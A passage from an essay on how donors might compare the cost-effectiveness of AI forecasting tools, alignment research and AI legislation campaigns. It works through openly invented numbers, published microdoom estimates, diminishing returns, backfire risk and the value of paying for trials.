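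Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, so forecasting projects now compete directly with other AI work for funding. This makes it easier to study which projects lose funding to others. For each grant, grantmakers could record which project they would otherwise have funded, then compare the two a few years later. They already use forecasts to test their own judgement about grants, so this wouldn't require many new procedures.

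The closure also shows that a funder can stop supporting a popular activity. The former top forecaster argues that donors who make risky bets in the hope of a few big successes have to drop the ones that fail. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that funders should respond to evidence, and is unsure whether the research will have enough impact. MacAskill plans to focus on AI for five years and then reconsider.

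These are sensible attitudes, but a stopping condition needs a specific result and a date. A forecasting team could promise to close or change direction if, after two years, an independent reviewer can't find three important decisions that its forecasts changed. Some people want forecasting organisations to earn money as a sign of their value, but a tool can be profitable without making AI safer. Campaigners could set a similar condition based on how many of the lawmakers who signed a statement go on to sponsor a bill.

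## Can the cost-effectiveness of these options be compared?

A forecasting tool, an alignment project and a campaign for a law can all aim to make the same catastrophe less likely, so a donor can compare them by how much risk each removes per dollar. This avoids some of the hardest questions in charity evaluation. For example, the donor doesn't need to estimate how many people will live in the future, because that number would multiply the value of every option equally.

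Published estimates measure risk reduction in basis points or "microdooms". A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so cutting a risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so one basis point of existential risk equals 100 microdooms.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a donor can spend $10 million on one of three projects. Every number in this example is made up.

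The forecasting tool can remove only the risk that comes from correctable error, say half of the total. It reaches 5% of the relevant decisions and removes 5% of the errors in them. The counterfactual share of that improvement is 20%, because other people would have made the rest anyway.

The alignment project can remove only the risk from technical failure, say 60% of the total. It solves 0.1% of the technical problem, and developers adopt 30% of what it finds.

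The law would cut the risk by 4% of its current level if the government fully enforced it. The donor's campaign adds one percentage point to the law's chance of passing, and enforcement is half as effective as full enforcement would be.

| Project | Calculation | Microdooms removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tool | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000025 | 25 | $40 million |
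| Law | 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00002 | 20 | $50 million |
| Alignment project | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.000018 | 18 | $56 million |

The shares for error and technical failure add up to more than 100% because they overlap. If a company misreads a safety test and releases a misaligned model, either better judgement or better alignment could have prevented the disaster.

In the model, the baseline risk doesn't affect the ranking, because it appears in all three rows. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree on which project is best, as long as they agree about everything else. But the ranking is sensitive to how well the tool works. If the tool removes 3.5% of errors instead of 5%, it drops from first place to last.

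Nobody knows these inputs that precisely. The tool's result depends on four inputs besides the baseline. Suppose they are independent and each could be three times too high or too low. The errors will partly cancel, so their product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4 = 9 rather than 3^4 = 81. The tool might remove anything from about 3 to 225 microdooms, while the best and worst projects in the table differ only by a factor of 1.4.

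The alignment estimate adds three uncertain factors, so the comparison depends on seven and is uncertain by a factor of about 18 (3^√7). If the table's numbers are middle estimates and each true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its estimate, the tool has about a 57% chance of being better than the alignment project.

Even this calculation is too simple. Some factors can't be three times too low, since a share can't exceed 100%, while others could be wrong by a factor of 100. The errors probably aren't independent either. A company willing to consult a forecasting tool may also be more willing to follow its advice, and if the errors are all in the same direction, the uncertainty is closer to 81 than to 9. The model also leaves out any help the tool gives to alignment researchers.

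### What halving the risk would mean

The 50% share for correctable error in the tool's estimate has some published support. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, claims that well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover would more than halve its probability. With a 10% baseline, near-complete success would therefore reduce that probability by at least 500 basis points. The $10 million tool would achieve 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005 of that reduction, so using the halving claim as the value of this one project would overstate its value about 2,000 times.

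The claim may also overstate what a complete solution would achieve. Finnveden describes what he would think if he learned that people were going to have accurate beliefs. That news would also suggest other things that lower the risk by themselves, such as that the warning signs were clear or that companies had time to study them. A tool that gave people accurate beliefs in the middle of a fierce race might reduce the risk less.

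Multiplying shares also assumes that a project that gets 1% of the way produces 1% of the benefit. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* argues that a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination might deserve even more priority than technical alignment. It lists as an advantage of this strategy that incremental progress is helpful, but warns that the bar for "good enough" might be quite high.

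Suppose four companies are about to make the same mistake, and one company making it is enough to cause a catastrophe. Correcting three of them would do little more than delay the catastrophe, so nearly all of the benefit comes from correcting the fourth. The model would instead assign a tool a quarter of the benefit for each company it corrects. Alignment research has the same problem if one company refuses to use a safe method.

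### What the published estimates assume

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the value of one more career in AI safety in three ways. If growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and every newcomer contributes equally, each career averts about 10 microdooms. If 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, but each newcomer contributes less than the one before, the next career averts 49. If the 350 people have already cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the impact, the average person has averted 286 and the median person 31.

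The figure of 286 is ten percentage points divided by 350 people, so it depends on how much the field is assumed to have achieved. The field has also grown, and with the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025, the 49 microdooms in the second calculation would fall to about 16.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses deliberately skeptical inputs. It assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 0.75%, that each doubling of total research removes 5% of that risk, and that a new researcher adds 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, with 30% of that addition being work nobody else would have done. These inputs imply that one early career removes roughly 0.02 microdooms, about 500 times less than the lowest of the other three estimates. The writer, a first-year university student, still valued the career as highly as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's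 recommended charities, because so many lives are at stake, but now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

Another approach divides the estimated cost of the whole field by the estimated risk it has removed. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before its publication, assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked on AI safety for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and have removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk. The result is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed.

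The estimated cost depends heavily on which average is used. The median is about $27 million per basis point of risk removed, but the mean is about $94 billion, because a basis point becomes extremely expensive in simulations where the field achieves almost nothing. Averaging the risk removed per dollar instead gives a cost of about $7 million per basis point. This is the right average for a donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible in expectation.

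The closest published estimate for lawmaking concerns an election. Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) argued for supporting Bores, a New York legislator, in his campaign for Congress. A commenter used Neyman's figures to calculate a cost of $4–5 million per basis point of existential risk reduced. On those figures, each $85,000 to $105,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win would lower existential risk by two basis points. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, reviewed Neyman's estimate and called for more people to do such reviews. Past elections can help estimate the cost of raising a candidate's chance of winning, but hardly anything, including the result of this election, can confirm how much a win would lower existential risk.

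The table puts these estimates side by side, assuming that a career costs $1 million.

| Estimate | What it prices | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | One more career | $350,000 to $10 million |
| Comment on Neyman's figures | Helping one candidate win | $4–5 million |
| NunoSempere | Technical AI safety | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Invented example above | A tool, a law or an alignment project | $40–56 million |

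These estimates don't show that elections are a better buy than alignment, because they come from different people guessing at different things. Errors are also easy to miss when almost any answer looks possible. NunoSempere quotes the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which $8–20 billion cuts existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point, about 80 times as much.

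The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned models that measure research instead of risk, in units of "quality-adjusted research years". *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares an undergraduate course, a university group, research stipends and the Atlas Fellowship, a rationality programme with some teaching on AI safety. It counts only the benefits to technical safety research, so the fellowship would get no credit for teaching a future official to reason better. These models can help a donor choose between a course and a stipend, but comparing either with epistemic AI would require deciding how many research years better decisions are worth, and people disagree about that.

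Rethink Priorities has built the most elaborate cost-effectiveness models. It described its 2023 version as inadequate for definitive comparisons, and that version left out projects to improve institutional decision-making, which are closely related to epistemic AI. The model drew random values for every input 150,000 times and averaged the results. When it allowed for a long future, the average for work on existential risk switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

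Rethink Priorities' 2026 model scores whole funds, so it doesn't separate alignment, governance and epistemic AI. It does show how much an AI fund's score can depend on a few very good outcomes. In *How the Donor Compass model works*, an AI fund scores about 1.1 × 10^30 for a donor who wants the best average result. For a donor who largely ignores the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes, it scores about −2.7 × 10^31, which makes it look harmful. GiveWell's score barely changes between the two donors, from 20,024 to 19,796.

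Economists have tried to estimate how much to spend in total on reducing AI risk. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, argues that spending 5% of GDP a year could therefore be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. This supports a bigger total budget, but it doesn't help a donor decide how to divide money among epistemic AI, alignment research and AI governance.

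In 2025, Effective Altruism Forum users discussed why nobody publishes GiveWell-style ratings for AI safety charities. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for estimates, even rough ones. Dickens replied that anyone could produce them, but would have to make up inputs that readers would dispute and that would radically change the results. He still thinks people should try more often. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, added that estimates go out of date quickly. For instance, a group that works with one political party might lose most of its value after an election.

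Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested making estimates for particular worldviews rather than one for everybody. That approach would suit epistemic AI. Someone who thinks correctable error causes half of the risk would estimate that the hypothetical tool averts 25 microdooms, while someone who thinks competition causes nearly all of it, and error only a tenth, would estimate 5.

### Diminishing returns

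The best use of additional money may depend on whether there is $10 million or $100 million to spend. Rethink Priorities' model accounts for this by allocating money in increments, recalculating before each one how much good another dollar would do in each fund and choosing the fund where it would do the most. In one example, it allocates $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear safety, because the estimated good per additional dollar starts out almost equal in the two funds and falls in each as it receives more money.

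The same method works for the invented projects. Suppose epistemic AI already gets $15 million a year, campaigns for the law get $90 million and alignment gets $1 billion. Suppose also that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to a field's annual funding, so it halves when the funding doubles.

| Field | First $10 million | Second $10 million | Third $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
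| Epistemic AI | 25 microdooms | 15 | 10.7 |
| Law | 20 | 18 | 16.4 |
| Alignment | 18 | 17.8 | 17.6 |

A donor with $100 million would give $10 million to epistemic AI, $20 million to the law and $70 million to alignment. Epistemic AI is the best use of the first dollars, but it gets only a tenth of the total because the field is so small that $10 million uses up many of its best opportunities. The fact that epistemic AI is neglected therefore does not by itself show that it should get a large share.

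A very young field might have increasing returns for a while, though, because the first $10 million might pay for test questions, training data and experienced founders that make later projects cheaper. Rethink Priorities asks fund managers and outside experts how fast returns fall in each fund. A donor could similarly ask epistemic AI teams what they would do with two or five times their budget.

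### Negative effects

None of the factors in the invented model can be negative, so it can't represent a project that does harm. Suppose the forecasting tool has a 20% chance of backfiring and adding as much risk as it would otherwise have removed. Its expected benefit falls from 25 microdooms to 25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 15, which puts it last. If the other two projects are equally likely to backfire, the ranking returns to its original order, so a donor needs to know which project is most likely to do harm.

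All three options could do harm. A government that trusts a wrong forecast might abandon a treaty that would have worked. NunoSempere worries that AI safety work may have alerted amoral people to how powerful AI could become, and notes that the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In policy, Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that one bad action can damage related efforts. For example, a clumsy campaign might make legislators less willing to meet the next group.

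### Paying to find out

Small grants can be valuable even if the projects achieve little, because funders learn from them whether the field deserves more money. Suppose there is a 20% chance that forecasting tools change decisions, and ignore diminishing returns. Each $10 million spent on the tools removes 125 microdooms if they do and none if they don't, so the average is still 25. The same amount spent on alignment research removes 18 either way.

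A donor with $50 million who has to choose immediately should put it all into forecasting tools and expect to remove 125 microdooms. Suppose a $1 million trial would reveal whether the tools work. The donor could put the remaining $49 million into forecasting tools if they do and into alignment if they don't. The expected result is 0.2 × 612.5 + 0.8 × 88.2, or about 193 microdooms. Spending 2% of the money on a trial increases the expected benefit by 54%.

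Real trials sometimes give wrong answers. If this one were right only 80% of the time, the expected result would be about 158 microdooms, still 26% better than choosing immediately. Diminishing returns would shrink the gain further, since a small field couldn't use $49 million this well.

A trial is worth paying for only if someone would act on the result. The research module in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, for example, values a research project by how much money it moves to something better, minus the good that the research budget could have done directly. A funder that commits $1 billion a year could therefore justify a much more expensive trial than a donor with $1 million, if it is willing to change its mind.

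Measuring how often a forecasting tool leads the people in charge to make a better decision would change the comparison most, and much more than further evidence that AI forecasts are accurate. In the invented model, this is the 5% of errors removed. If the true figure is 1%, the tool removes only 5 microdooms and comes last by a wide margin, but at 20% it removes 100 and easily comes first.

Researchers could measure how much an epistemic AI tool improves ordinary decisions at AI companies, regulators and foundations, such as which safety tests to run or which grants to make. They would record each team's initial plan, then give the tool's advice to a random half of the teams. Experts who didn't know which teams had received the advice would judge whether each final decision was better than the initial plan. If 10% of decisions improved without the tool and 20% improved with it, a trial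 of about 400 decisions would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A donor could fund a trial of an epistemic AI tool to see whether it improves decisions. Alignment research has no equally good test, because the models that matter most don't exist yet. The trial would miss the rarest and most important decisions, such as whether to slow down during an AI race. But if the tool rarely improved even ordinary decisions, the donor would have a good reason to spend the rest of the money elsewhere.
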